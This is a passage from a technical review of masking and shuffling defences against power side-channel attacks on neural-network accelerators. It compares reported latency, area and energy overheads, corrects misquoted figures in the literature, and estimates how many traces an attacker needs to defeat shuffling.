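Energy rises much more than area, perhaps because memory and control circuits take up much of the chip and don't grow in proportion to the number of shares, while the extra shares use energy in every masked operation. Energy matters more than area for a battery-powered device. If inference uses a fifth of the device's energy before masking, an energy ratio of 5.5 for inference raises the total by 90% and cuts the battery life almost in half.

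The FPGA designs may also have large energy overheads. MaskedNet takes 2.27 times as long to run as its baseline and uses more than twice as many LUTs and flip-flops. If power grew in proportion to area, its energy ratio would be about 5.2, close to the figure for this chip. This is only a rough guess, since many of the added components may be idle for part of the run. BoMaNet's 3.5% increase in latency is a very poor guide to its energy use, because the masked adder and the random number generators switch far more bits per cycle.

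Ganesan and colleagues also give a latency overhead of 1.4 times for Maji's chip and say that it supports only fully connected layers. The paper's abstract mentions neither. Dubey and Aysu state that the earlier 2022 conference paper on the chip gives no latency numbers, so they had to assume one for their own comparison. The 1.4 figure therefore needs confirmation before anyone uses it to choose a design. If the latency overhead and the energy ratio of 5.5 are both correct and refer to the same workload, the masked chip draws 5.5 / 1.4 = 3.9 times as much power as the unprotected one.

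Dubey and Aysu have also put their RISC-V design on a custom chip, using a 130-nanometre process. The layout covers 10 square millimetres and includes 16 kilobytes of memory in eight banks. That memory could hold at most 131,072 one-bit weights, while a BNN with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs has more than 400,000. The finished chips arrived just before the paper was due, so the paper has no measurements from them.

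### Convolutions, multi-bit weights and larger models

ModuloNET also includes a masked convolutional network, which Dubey and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. A convolution is a weighted sum, so the arithmetic shares and the two adders work as before. The pooling layer needs a masked AND gate, which takes an extra cycle, and the chip avoids the delay by alternating between two regions.

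The hardware version has one convolutional layer, while the version the team trained in software has six. The larger network would not have fit on their FPGA. The team argues that more layers would add mostly time, not area, because all the layers share the same adders and gadgets. That is true of the logic in a design that computes one sum at a time, but more layers would still need more memory for weights.

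MaskedNet predicts that the cost of its defences will grow roughly in line with the number of neurons, layers and bits. The unprotected design grows too, so the overhead ratio need not change. The type of masking affects that ratio more. With arithmetic shares and unmasked weights, an eight-bit weight needs one multiplication per share, so the weighted sum still costs about twice as much as without masking. With BoMaNet's Boolean shares, the chip would have to build the product by adding up to eight shifted copies of the input, which takes up to seven more masked additions for each weight. This makes BoMaNet's method a poor fit for multi-bit networks.

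*Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* proposes a residue number system for convolutional networks. The system stores a number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. With 3, 5 and 7, for example, 23 becomes 2, 3 and 2. The chip can add and multiply each remainder separately, much as it does with arithmetic shares. But the remainders of 23 are the same on every run, so the representation would need added randomness to count as masking.

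The BNN designs give little evidence of how much overhead masking would add to a large model. The biggest has 2.9 million one-bit weights and computes one sum at a time. At that rate, with a 24 MHz clock, a model with a billion weights would take about 42 seconds per pass. A practical accelerator would need thousands of multipliers in parallel, so its designer would have to choose, as in MaskedNet, between duplicating a large block and using it twice.

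Masking transformers, the networks behind language models, would require extra computation. In the BNNs, each multiplication combines a masked value with an unmasked weight, which takes two products. A transformer's attention layers also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the weights in earlier layers. If each value is split into two shares, multiplying the pair takes four products and needs fresh randomness to combine those products safely. Attention also usually includes softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials and division, neither of which can be computed on each share separately. BoMaNet lists softmax among the operations that future work on masking would have to cover.

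## Putting the masking figures on one scale

Masking multiplies the area-delay product of the small BNN accelerators by about 3.6 to 6.1. This factor is the area ratio times the latency ratio, so it accounts for designs that reduce one by increasing the other. The two figures usually quoted together, 2.8 times the latency and 5.9 times the area, come from different designs, so their product of 16.5 doesn't apply to either one.

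### A procedure for comparing overheads

A reader who wants to compare two published overheads can take these steps:

1. Find the paper that measured the figure, and take the number from its results table. Abstracts can differ from the table, as MaskedNet's does.
2. Write down the baseline: which unprotected design, with how many adders, and whether the figure covers a block or the whole chip.
3. Turn every increase into a ratio, so that 3.5% becomes 1.035 and 64% becomes 1.64.
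4. Take latency and area from the same version of the same design.
5. Scale the cycle counts to one network.
6. Note which values the design masks, how many traces the testers recorded, and what they did with them.

The baseline can matter more than everything else on this list. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) adds a random delay to each activation function so that an attacker can't identify the function from its running time. On the microcontroller tested, ReLU took an average of 0.02 milliseconds without the delay and 6.31 milliseconds with it, about 300 times as long. Yet the reported overhead is only 2.8% to 11%, because the baseline is a whole neuron with 4,096 inputs, whose multiplications and additions take about 90 milliseconds. With the same delay, a neuron with ten inputs would take about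 26 times as long as it would without the delay.

That baseline is also slow. The team switched off compiler optimizations, and a single multiplication took about 80 clock cycles. The same delay would be a larger percentage of a faster baseline.

### Latency and area from two designs

Ganesan and colleagues cite MaskedNet and BoMaNet together for latency overheads of "up to 2.8×" and area overheads of "up to 5.9×". These match the papers' abstracts as separate maxima, but they don't describe a single accelerator with both overheads.

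| Figures used | Latency ratio | Area ratio | Area-delay product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two maxima joined | 2.8 | 5.9 | 16.5 |
| MaskedNet, from its abstract | 2.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| MaskedNet, from its results table | 2.27 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| BoMaNet | 1.035 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| ModuloNET | 1.00 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Correcting MaskedNet's latency changes the ranking. With 2.8, masking looks slightly more expensive for MaskedNet than for BoMaNet. With 2.27, it is clearly cheaper.

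A later calculation by the same team supports the lower figure. In the extended BoMaNet paper, Dubey and colleagues multiply each design's LUTs and flip-flops by its cycles. The result for BoMaNet is 68 times MaskedNet's without protection and 80 times MaskedNet's with masking, so masking raises BoMaNet's product by 80 / 68 = 1.18 times as much. That matches 6.1 / 5.2. If MaskedNet's latency ratio were really 2.8, the answer would have been about 0.95. (The paper attributes the 80 to the version with the faster adder, but its own table gives 80 for the original adder and 74 for the faster one.)

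Dubey and colleagues call a direct comparison of the two designs unfair, because MaskedNet works in parallel and BoMaNet does one addition at a time. That is a good reason not to attribute the factor of 80 to masking, but the factor should still matter to someone choosing a chip, since the two networks are nearly the same size and do the same job. In the unprotected BoMaNet, the adder takes up 10 of 1,833 LUTs, so nearly all the logic supports one small adder. A masked design can have a low overhead ratio and still be inefficient if its unprotected baseline is inefficient.

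The factor of 80 is approximate because MaskedNet ran on a Kintex-7 FPGA and BoMaNet on a Spartan-6, and neither product includes the memory blocks.

### A lost percent sign

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) gives BoMaNet's latency overhead as 3.5×, but Dubey and colleagues reported 3.5%. At the 24 MHz clock they used for testing, the unprotected network takes 119 milliseconds and the masked one takes 122. With an overhead of 3.5×, the masked network would take 416 milliseconds.

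This is probably a copying error. Two of the authors, Breier and Hou, also worked on the 2023 paper about random delays, which quotes the 3.5% correctly.

The mistake makes BoMaNet look worse than MaskedNet in both latency and area. It puts BoMaNet at 3.5 times the latency and 5.9 times the area of its unmasked version, while Puškáč and colleagues give MaskedNet twice the latency and 2.7 times the LUTs. BoMaNet does have the larger area ratio, but it is almost as fast as its unmasked version. The wrong figures would also give it an area-delay product of 20.7 instead of 6.1.

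Both papers that quote these figures propose shuffling as a defence with lower overhead than masking, and both errors overstate masking's overhead. Shuffling may still be a good choice, but these figures aren't a sound basis for choosing it over masking.

### One network for every design

A cycle count is hard to interpret without the size of the network. BoMaNet takes 2.94 million cycles and the RISC-V coprocessor 10,150, mostly because BoMaNet's network needs over 300 times as many additions.

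Dubey and colleagues put several designs on one scale by converting their latencies to a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 neurons and ten outputs. This network needs 784 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 406,528 additions. The RISC-V test network needs 8,832, so the conversion is

10,150 × 406,528 / 8,832 = 467,194 cycles

Their table identifies the other designs only by reference number. They are BoMaNet, ModuloNET, the chip by Maji and colleagues, and the masked software library by Athanasiou and colleagues, which was already timed on a network of this size. Adding the unmasked runs, scaled in the same way, shows where the different overheads come from:

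| Design | Masked cycles | Unmasked cycles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMaNet | 421,000 | 408,000 | 1.03 |
| ModuloNET | 407,000 | 407,000 (assumed) | 1.00 |
| RISC-V coprocessor | 467,000 | 230,000 | 2.03 |
| Chip by Maji and colleagues | 400,000 (assumed) | none | none |
| Software library | 19.7 million | 3.6 million | 5.4 |

The RISC-V chip has a masking overhead of "2 times" and the other design has an overhead of 3.5%, but both need almost the same number of cycles with masking on. The RISC-V chip's ratio is higher because it also uses its second datapath when masking is off, so it takes fewer cycles unmasked.

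The conversion assumes that every design performs one addition per cycle and that latency grows in proportion to the number of additions. Dubey and colleagues had no latency to convert for Maji's chip, so they used its number of additions as the cycle count. They note that the real chip performs eight additions per cycle, which would lower the figure to about 51,000 cycles, so that row doesn't show how fast the chip is.

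Proportional scaling also flatters BoMaNet. Its adder works on 101 neurons in rotation, and 512 is not a multiple of 101. The hidden layer would need six rounds, the last of them nearly empty, and the ten outputs would need a round of their own:

784 × 606 + 512 × 101 = 526,816 cycles

That is 30% more than an unprotected design with one adder, not 3.5% more. Using 505 hidden neurons would avoid most of the waste and reduce the overhead to about 11%.

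The scaled figure for the RISC-V coprocessor may be too high. Of its 10,150 cycles, 1,318 are spent on work other than additions. If that work grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of weights, the total for the larger network would be about 412,000 cycles instead of 467,000. The coprocessor would then be faster than BoMaNet, although the scaled table shows it as slower. Differences of 10% or 20% in this table are too small to rank the designs.

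MaskedNet is missing from the comparison because it performs hundreds of additions per cycle. It would need between 1,000 and 2,100 cycles for this network, depending on how much of its start-up work stays the same, but it uses five times as many LUTs and flip-flops as BoMaNet and ten times as many as the RISC-V chip.

The library takes 42 times as many cycles as the RISC-V coprocessor, a gap between software and hardware too large for any of these corrections to close. But the library ran on a desktop processor, which has a much faster clock. At 3 GHz, its 19.7 million cycles take 6.6 milliseconds, while the RISC-V design would take 47 milliseconds at the 10 MHz its designers used for testing. A fair comparison in seconds would need the library's timing on a real microcontroller and the highest clock rate that each FPGA design can reach.

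### The designs side by side

The next table applies the procedure to the main designs. Ratios are protected cost divided by baseline cost.

| Design | Figure as quoted | Figure in the source | Baseline | What the masking covers | Traces tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metis | 141× latency | Overhead 21 to 141 times lower | Code morphing in software | Marked memory regions; the rest is hiding | 1 million, attack failed |
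| Processor by Stangherlin and Sachdev | Not usually quoted | Area 6.5, cycles 1.00 | Same core, without memory | Every signal except clock and reset | Attack succeeded with 6,200 |
| RISC-V coprocessor | 2× latency | Cycles 2.03 | Same chip, masking off | Inputs, sums and activations | 1 million per group, leakage test |
| MaskedNet | 2.8× latency | Cycles 2.27, area 2.3 | 783 adders in parallel | Inputs, sums and activations, but not the sign bits of shares | 100,000, attack failed; second-order attack succeeded with 3,700 |
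| BoMaNet | 5.9× area, 3.5× latency | Area 5.9, cycles 1.03 | One adder | Inputs, sums and activations | 2 million, leakage test |
| BoMaNet with the faster adder | 4.7× area-delay | Area 5.5, cycles 1.03 | One adder | Inputs, sums and activations | Millions, but only in two short windows |
| ModuloNET | Not usually quoted | Area 3.6, cycles 1.00 | One adder | Inputs, sums and activations | 1 million per group, leakage test |
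| Chip by Maji and colleagues | 1.4× latency, 1.64× area | Area 1.64, energy 5.5 | Unprotected accelerator | Inputs as well as the model | 2 million |
| Library by Athanasiou and colleagues | 2 to 5 times | Cycles 2.4 to 5.5, or up to 31.7 without reusing random numbers | Same library, unmasked | Weights, inputs, sums and activations | 1 million, on a tiny network |

The best comparison is between ModuloNET and the two versions of BoMaNet. The same research group built all three, none of them masks the weights, the networks are within about 3% of each other in size, and the baseline is an unprotected design with one adder. On this evidence, arithmetic shares clearly add less overhead than Boolean ones for a BNN.

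MaskedNet is comparable to these three only on area-delay product, because its baseline is so different, and it provides less protection. The RISC-V coprocessor uses ModuloNET's method, so a reader can compare the two on total area and scaled cycles. The coprocessor needs 8,778 LUTs and flip-flops, including the processor core, while ModuloNET needs 10,644. However, the coprocessor is designed for layers of 64 neurons, and a version for 784 inputs might need wider adders and more storage.

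The remaining rows can't be ranked against each other. Metis and the masked processor protect general programs, and most of Metis's protection comes from hiding rather than masking. The software library masks the weights, which takes extra multiplications that the FPGA designs avoid. Maji's chip protects private inputs, a harder task than protecting the model alone.

Dubey and colleagues expect their relative overheads to hold in designs with deeper pipelines or more parallel units, though they add that the exact amounts need further research. This is plausible for arithmetic shares, which mostly duplicate ordinary adders, but it would be badly wrong for BoMaNet's Boolean adders because the adder is such a small part of that design's baseline.

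The trace counts in the last column aren't all directly comparable either. BoMaNet contrasts its two million traces with the 40,000 at which it says MaskedNet leaks. The 40,000 figure comes from sorting traces by the hidden sign bit, which an attacker can't do, while BoMaNet's figure comes from a general leakage test.

The traces also differ in how finely they were sampled. The oscilloscope took about five samples per clock cycle for BoMaNet, ten for MaskedNet, 12 for the RISC-V chip and 333 for BoMaNet's faster adder. A million traces at 333 samples per cycle are a more demanding test than a million at five. The number of traces is also partly a matter of convention. The RISC-V team chose a million because earlier papers at the same conference had used that many, though the team notes that some used only 100,000.

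### Energy and random bits

Ranking the accelerators by energy could give a different order from ranking them by area-delay product. If the quoted latency ratio of 1.4 for Maji's chip is correct, its area-delay product is 1.64 × 1.4 = 2.3, the lowest of any accelerator here. Its energy ratio is 5.5, more than twice that product. Without energy figures for the other accelerators, we can't tell whether masking adds more energy use to ModuloNET, which has a product of 3.6, or to Maji's chip.

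The generators that supply random bits affect the ranking. BoMaNet uses Trivium, a standard cipher that expands an 80-bit key into up to 2⁶⁴ bits. BoMaNet's area figures include these generators, but the breakdown lists no source of fresh keys. Metis's area figure leaves out its generator.

Which of the two versions of BoMaNet is smaller depends on the size of their random number generators. The faster adder's generators take up 6,028 LUTs and flip-flops, compared with 2,502 for the original adder's, but the design with the faster adder is still smaller overall, with an area ratio of 5.5 against 5.9. The order would change if a stricter security standard required generators about 37% larger. With generators twice the size, the ratios would be 7.5 for the faster adder and 6.8 for the original, making the original the better choice.

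## What shuffling costs, and why designers turn to it

In tests by Ganesan and colleagues, shuffling made neural networks take between 0.14% and 271% longer to run. The high figures come from shuffling in software, which roughly doubled the running time on average. BLACKJACK, the shuffling hardware they designed, produced the low ones. They give its average increase as 0.56%, but their own results average 0.65%. Puškáč and colleagues report an increase of only 4% to 10% for a software method that draws one random order per layer instead of one per neuron.

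### The case for shuffling

A shuffled chip doesn't need shares or special gadgets for functions such as ReLU and softmax. It multiplies each weight by its input once, as an unprotected chip does, and only the order changes. An eight-bit weight takes no more shuffling than a one-bit weight, and the owner doesn't have to retrain the network.

Accuracy stays the same too, because a sum of integers doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This is only approximately true in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every addition. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The differences in a trained network are normally far smaller than in this example, and the networks Ganesan and colleagues tested use fixed-point numbers, which avoid the problem.

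Neural networks also have far more operations to shuffle than ciphers do. Designers who shuffle AES usually reorder its 16 table lookups, which have about 21 trillion possible orders. A neuron with 64 weights has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and the largest layer in the BLACKJACK tests has 5,760 inputs. These numbers help explain why designers find shuffling attractive for neural networks, but they don't measure the protection, because an attacker doesn't have to try every order.

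In their 2026 paper on parallelism, Brosch and colleagues add that shuffling is easier to implement than masking and needs fewer random numbers. The claim about random numbers holds for the masked accelerators. BLACKJACK, which uses shuffling, needs four random bits per multiplication, while ModuloNET, which uses masking, needs 96 per addition. But the masked software library by Athanasiou and colleagues can use as few as nine random numbers for a layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons. Shuffling 784 weights so that every order is equally likely takes at least 6,400 random bits.

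### Shuffling in software

Programs usually shuffle with the Fisher–Yates algorithm. It starts with a list of indices and works backwards from the last position. At each position it draws a random number, divides it by the number of positions left, and uses the remainder to choose which entry to swap in. Here it shuffles four weights:

| Position | Random number | Remainder | List after the swap |
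|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 mod 4 = 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 mod 3 = 2 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 mod 2 = 0 | 3, 0, 2, 1 |

The program then multiplies weight 3 first, followed by weights 0, 2 and 1. The three steps have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible outcomes, one for each order of four items.

Brosch, Probst and Sigl (2022), in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, applied shuffling to a neural network on a microcontroller and described the computational overhead as low. Ganesan and colleagues put it at 18%, for a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons. They then timed seven larger models in a simulator of the ARM M0+, a very small processor. The percentages are increases in running time:

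| Model | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers (inputs × outputs) | Software shuffling | BLACKJACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 0 | 768×128, 128×10 | 75.82% | 1.15% |
| Keyword spotting | 0 | 250×144, 144×144, 144×10 | 59.10% | 1.12% |
| Digit recognition, convolutional | 2 | 150×20, 20×10 | 39.90% | 0.19% |
| Activity recognition | 1 | 5632×128, 128×128, 128×6 | 271.36% | 0.21% |
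| Gesture recognition | 3 | 5760×128, 128×10 | 100.06% | 0.14% |
| Heart monitoring | 0 | 128×1024, 1024×1024, 1024×140 | 75.06% | 1.17% |
| Seizure detection | 0 | 2854×179 | 86.74% | 0.58% |
| Average | | | 101.15% | 0.65% |

The shape of the layers accounts for much of the variation. The software draws a new order for every neuron, so for a fully connected layer with 768 inputs and 128 outputs, it shuffles 98,304 list entries for 98,304 multiplications. In a convolutional layer, it shuffles the channels, rows and columns but leaves the positions inside each kernel in sequence. With a 3×3 kernel, each step of the shuffled loops therefore performs nine multiplications, which reduces the shuffling overhead per multiplication.

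Ganesan and colleagues attribute the activity network's 271% slowdown to its large fully connected layer, but this can't be the whole explanation. The four models with only fully connected layers slow down by 59% to 87%, and adding a convolutional layer should lower the percentage. To reach 271%, shuffling would have to add several times as much time per weight in the activity network's first fully connected layer as in the layers of those four models, and the paper doesn't show why it would. Excluding this network lowers the average software slowdown from 101% to 73%.

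They also attribute the 18% in the earlier work to its tiny network. But size alone shouldn't make that much difference if the program shuffles once per neuron, because the shuffling and the multiplications grow together. The processor may matter more. According to Puškáč and colleagues, the earlier team used an ARM Cortex-M4, which has a division instruction. The M0+ has to do each division in software, and Fisher–Yates needs one for every swap.

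### How division reveals the order

Software division also leaks the shuffled order. The routine on the M0+ shifts and subtracts, much like long division on paper. The number of steps and the power drawn at each step both depend on the dividend and divisor.

The attacker already knows the divisor, because it counts down by one with each swap. The duration of the division narrows down the random number, and Ganesan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the exact number from the details of the trace. They report 100% accuracy from a single trace. With the random numbers, the attacker can repeat the swaps to find the order for that run and put the multiplications back in their usual places. An ordinary correlation attack then works as it would without shuffling.

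One trace is enough because software division takes many cycles, and each cycle gives the attacker another reading. A hardware divider would give fewer readings, but Ganesan and colleagues did not test one.

Puškáč and colleagues changed the algorithm so that the division no longer reveals the remainder. Suppose the program needs 30 mod 7, which is 2. It keeps a secret pair of numbers for each divisor. For 7, the pair might be 3 and 5, because their product, 15, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The program multiplies 30 by 3 and adds a random multiple of 7, such as 28, to get 118. It then divides 118 by 7, which leaves a remainder of 6. An attacker may learn both 118 and 6 from this division.

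The program then multiplies the 6 by 5 and reduces the result modulo 7, which gives 2, the remainder it wanted. It does this with Blakely's method, which builds up the product one bit at a time and subtracts 7 whenever the total is 7 or more. This avoids a second division that could be attacked, and the attacker can't get from 6 to 2 without knowing the 5.

### What the repaired version costs

Puškáč and colleagues tested their method on a Cortex-M4. The abstract gives a time overhead of 4% for layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% for layers of 1,000, both measured over a network that already uses ordinary Fisher–Yates shuffling. The overhead over a network that doesn't shuffle at all is 4% to 10%, which is the range to use when deciding whether to shuffle.

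The shuffling routine itself slows down much more. Puškáč and colleagues give its overhead as 2.48× for 100 items and 3.38× for 1,000, without saying whether these are ratios or increases. This adds little to the total time because all the neurons in a layer share one order. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs shuffles 100 items for 10,000 multiplications, while a layer ten times as wide shuffles 1,000 items for a million. Because the routine also gets slower per item, the relative overhead of the repair should be lower in the wider layer by a factor of somewhat less than ten, and it fell by a factor of eight.

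Sharing one order across a layer would speed up the software on the M0+ too. For the digit-recognition network with 128 neurons in its main layer, the program would spend less than a hundredth as much time drawing orders, although it would still have to look up each index in the list. Sharing also weakens the protection, because an attacker who finds the order for one neuron then knows it for the whole layer.

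The repair also needs two extra arrays, each with two fewer entries than the largest layer has neurons. Puškáč and colleagues describe this as twice the size of the largest layer, measuring size in neurons rather than weights. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, with four bytes per entry, the arrays take about 8 kilobytes, while the layer's million weights take 4 megabytes in 32-bit floating point.

Shuffling can also protect a single small step. *Cracking the AI Nut*, a 2025 poster by Wu, Wu and colleagues, shuffles the order in which a microcontroller compares its ten output scores, so that a trace no longer shows which class scored highest. The poster doesn't report the overhead, but shuffling ten items takes only nine swaps per run.

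### How BLACKJACK shuffles in hardware

BLACKJACK produces a random order using 16 counters per loop, without a stored list or division. Each counter covers its own section of the indices. For a neuron with 784 weights, the first counter runs from 0 to 48, the second from 49 to 97, and so on. Ganesan and colleagues estimate that storing lists on the chip for four loops of up to 16,384 steps would add 61% to the chip's area.

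For each multiplication, four random bits select one of the 16 counters. The counter supplies the index of the next weight and then goes up by one. If the selected counter has reached its end, the circuit moves to the nearest one that still has indices left. The circuit uses every index exactly once, but there are fewer possible orders than with Fisher–Yates because each counter always counts upwards. With ten weights and two counters, for example, there are 252 orders instead of 3,628,800.

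BLACKJACK has four sets of counters, so it can shuffle up to four nested loops. Two new processor instructions control the counters. One loads their starting and final values before a layer begins, and the other reads the next index. The circuit needs three cycles to choose an index, but it does this while the processor is busy with the previous multiplication, so the read takes only one cycle. The programmer has to add these instructions to the loops and recompile. BLACKJACK also has to be part of the chip's design, so it can't protect microcontrollers already on sale.

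### Where BLACKJACK's figures come from

Ganesan and colleagues give the costs as percentage increases:

| Cost | Shuffling circuit | Random number generator | Total | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 2.20% | 0.26% | 2.46% | Whole M0+ chip | Synthesis for a 65-nanometre process |
| Power | 2.22% | 1.06% | 3.28% | M0+ processor | Synthesis, at 24 MHz |
| Latency | 0.65% | none | 0.65% (stated as 0.56%) | Same program, unshuffled | Simulation |

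The 0.56% may be a typing error for 0.65%. The difference is small, but Ganesan and colleagues compare 0.56% with the overheads of masking, so other papers are likely to repeat it.

The figures for the random number generator come from a published design, and the others come from design software or a simulator. Nobody measured the time or power of a manufactured BLACKJACK. Synthesis is a standard way to estimate area, but the power figure is less certain. For the attack tests, the team used a real M0+ without shuffling hardware and loaded it with shuffled orders calculated in advance.

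Multiplying the power and latency ratios gives an energy increase of about 4% over the processor alone. The circuit shouldn't add to this by slowing the clock, because it can run at up to 258 MHz and the processor runs at 24 MHz.

The 1.15% increase in latency that Ganesan and colleagues report for digit recognition is harder to accept as a general figure. Reading an index adds one cycle to each multiplication, and they say the processor spends seven cycles between reads in the innermost loop, so latency would increase by 14%. For the increase to be only 1.15%, each pass through the loop would have to take about 87 cycles.

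The software result suggests that the loop really does take about 87 cycles. A 76% increase would then add 66 cycles per weight, which is believable for generating a random number, doing a software division and making a swap. The same increase on a seven-cycle loop would add only about five cycles, which is far too few for that work. The seven-cycle figure may therefore be a minimum that the test programs never came close to.

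Both overheads would be higher, relative to running time, in better-optimized code. If a multiplication and its memory accesses took only seven cycles, BLACKJACK would add about 14% to the running time, and the same 66 cycles of software shuffling would make the program take about ten times as long. Hardware shuffling would still add far less time than drawing an order for every neuron in software, but its overhead would no longer be negligible.

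The extended version of BoMaNet randomizes only the starting point, which needs even less area but gives a neuron with 784 inputs only 784 possible orders.

### Shuffling the instructions of any program

BLACKJACK shuffles only the loops that a programmer marks. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) presents a processor that shuffles the instructions of any program without changes to the software. The processor is based on Ibex, the RISC-V core that Metis also modifies.

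ShuffleV keeps the next few instructions, usually four, in a buffer and runs one at random from those whose inputs are ready. It also has spare registers, because programs often reuse a register for unrelated values, which would otherwise force the instructions into a fixed order. Most of the lost time comes from branches, because the core can't fetch further instructions until it knows where a branch leads, and then it has to refill the buffer.

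ShuffleV takes 9% to 13% more cycles than plain Ibex to run six image-recognition networks with 1.7 to 25.6 million parameters, at the same 50 MHz clock. With ShuffleV, the whole test system uses 23% more LUTs and 17% more flip-flops. The processor core is only about half of that larger system, so the core's LUT count probably rises by about 60%.

Narkthong and colleagues also measured energy on an FPGA board. One run of a small neural network took 3.24 millijoules on Ibex and 3.69 on ShuffleV, an increase of 14%. ShuffleV can also insert dummy instructions at random, which raised the energy to 3.96 millijoules, 22% more than Ibex. In a short test program with five multiplications, shuffling alone added 13.7% to the running time, and shuffling with dummy instructions added 41.8%.

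On AES encryption with the same four-instruction buffer, the team reports that running time rose by only 3.1%, but this conflicts with the energy measurements. Energy per encryption rose by 17% even though average power fell, which is only possible if the program took at least 17% longer on the board. The 3.1% may come from the team's simulator, which counts stalled cycles. Even a 17% increase would be well below the slowdown from Metis, which takes 1.8 to 2.35 times as long as an unprotected core on AES, according to Narkthong and colleagues. Metis adds instructions, while ShuffleV mostly rearranges existing ones.

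### Random delays and parallel channels

Breier and colleagues add random delays to activation functions, a narrower form of hiding. These delays don't change the timing of a neuron's multiplications relative to one another, so the weights need separate protection.

The reported overhead ranges from 2.8% with the shortest delay to 11% with the longest, and the average delay adds about 7%. The team intended the delay to average only 0.6 milliseconds, about a tenth of what they measured. The intended delay would have added less than 1%.

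Accelerators can also hide weights by working on several at once. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, Zhu, Lin and Zhou (2025) rearrange a convolutional layer so that the chip multiplies one input by weights from several channels in the same cycle. An attacker then measures the combined power of these multiplications. The order stays the same on every run, so the method needs no random numbers.

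In FPGA tests on the first convolutional layer of three networks, the attack's average success rate fell from 97.13% to 5.46%, but the result depended on how many channels ran in parallel. The attack still succeeded about 24% of the time with six channels, but less than 4.5% of the time with eight or more. This agrees with the 2026 experiments by Brosch and colleagues, who could no longer extract weights reliably once eight units processed the same input together.

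Zhu and colleagues say that designers can optimize the layout for either 83.64% fewer resources or 83.01% better timing, but not both. The baseline is unclear, because the abstract mentions both the original layout and a masked design. If the comparison is with masking, the first figure means that the masked design is about six times as large as the shuffled one. If it is with the original layout, the protected layer is much smaller than the unprotected one.

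Parallel channels make the most sense on chips that already have many multipliers, where there are fewer sequential steps to shuffle. A chip that computes all the neurons of a layer at once can't reorder them, although it can still shuffle the inputs. Brosch and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling mainly for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 multiplications at a time.

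## How much protection shuffling gives, and how to choose

Ganesan and colleagues say that an attacker would need centuries to break BLACKJACK. A standard estimate from cryptography puts the time between minutes and weeks. The estimates differ so much because Ganesan and colleagues count the possible orders of the operations, while an attacker only needs enough traces to pick out one operation. Nobody seems to have settled the question with a large attack on the hardware. Masking has limits too, and it may protect less than shuffling on a chip with little noise in its power measurements.

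### Counting the orders

Ganesan and colleagues assume that recovering M shuffled weights takes about M! traces, one for each possible order. A neuron with 64 weights has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so recording the traces would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces a second, roughly the speed of their equipment. BLACKJACK's 16 counters allow fewer orders, which reduces the time to 3 × 10⁵⁶ years.

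But an attacker doesn't have to see every order, because correlation analysis works on averages. If a weight comes first in one run out of 16, a sixteenth of the readings at that moment contain its signal. Enough traces will distinguish that signal from the noise, however many ways the chip can arrange the other 63 weights.

Attackers can break shuffled AES without collecting one trace for each of its 21 trillion possible orders, which would be impossible in practice. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues (2012) attacked it on an ordinary 8-bit microcontroller in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*. Even their simplest attack, which adds up the readings from all 16 lookups, eventually succeeded.

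Puškáč and colleagues similarly calculate that, with their repaired software shuffle, an attacker would need about a million years to try every value of the secret numbers that hide the divisions, even for layers of 20 neurons. But an attacker who averages over the orders doesn't need those numbers.

### How many traces an attacker needs

Suppose the reading at one moment has a correlation of ρ with the right guess. A correlation measured from N traces has a random error of about 1/√N. The attacker therefore needs a number of traces proportional to 1/ρ² to distinguish the right guess from the error, so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed.

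Suppose the chip shuffles its operations so that the one the attacker wants falls in a given time slot in one run out of p. In the other runs, the attacker measures unrelated operations, which add nothing to the correlation on average. The correlation therefore drops from ρ to ρ/p, and the attacker needs p² times as many traces. Dubey and colleagues use this rule in the extended BoMaNet paper and credit it to Mangard and others.

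The attacker can often do better by adding the readings from all t slots where the operation might fall. The sum always includes the right reading, so the signal keeps its full strength. The variance of the sum is t times as large, so its standard deviation grows by a factor of √t. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues note that the correlation then falls by a factor of √t instead of t, and the attacker needs only t times as many traces.

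If 16 operations run in a random order, an attack that took 100 traces without shuffling would take 25,600 if the attacker uses a single time slot, or 1,600 if the attacker adds all 16 slots together.

### What the rule predicts for BLACKJACK

Each of BLACKJACK's 16 counters starts at the beginning of its own section, so only 16 of a neuron's weights can come first, each in one run out of 16. If the chip also shuffles the neurons, each of these weights in a given neuron comes first in one run out of 256.

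The table applies the rule to the main layer of the digit-recognition network, which has 768 inputs and 128 neurons. It starts from 100 traces, the number Ganesan and colleagues needed to attack their small unshuffled network.

| Readings the attacker uses | Traces, only weights shuffled | Traces, weights and neurons shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| The first one only | 25,600 | 6.6 million |
| The first 20 added together (from each of the first 20 neurons, if neurons are shuffled) | 3,800 | 145,000 |
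| All of them added together | 76,800 | 9.8 million |

Collecting 6.6 million traces at 1,000 a second takes less than two hours. The first two rows apply only to the weights at the start of each counter's section. In the second row, adding so few readings works so well because each of these weights has a 72% chance of appearing among the first 20. The last row applies to every weight and would be the same for a perfectly random order.

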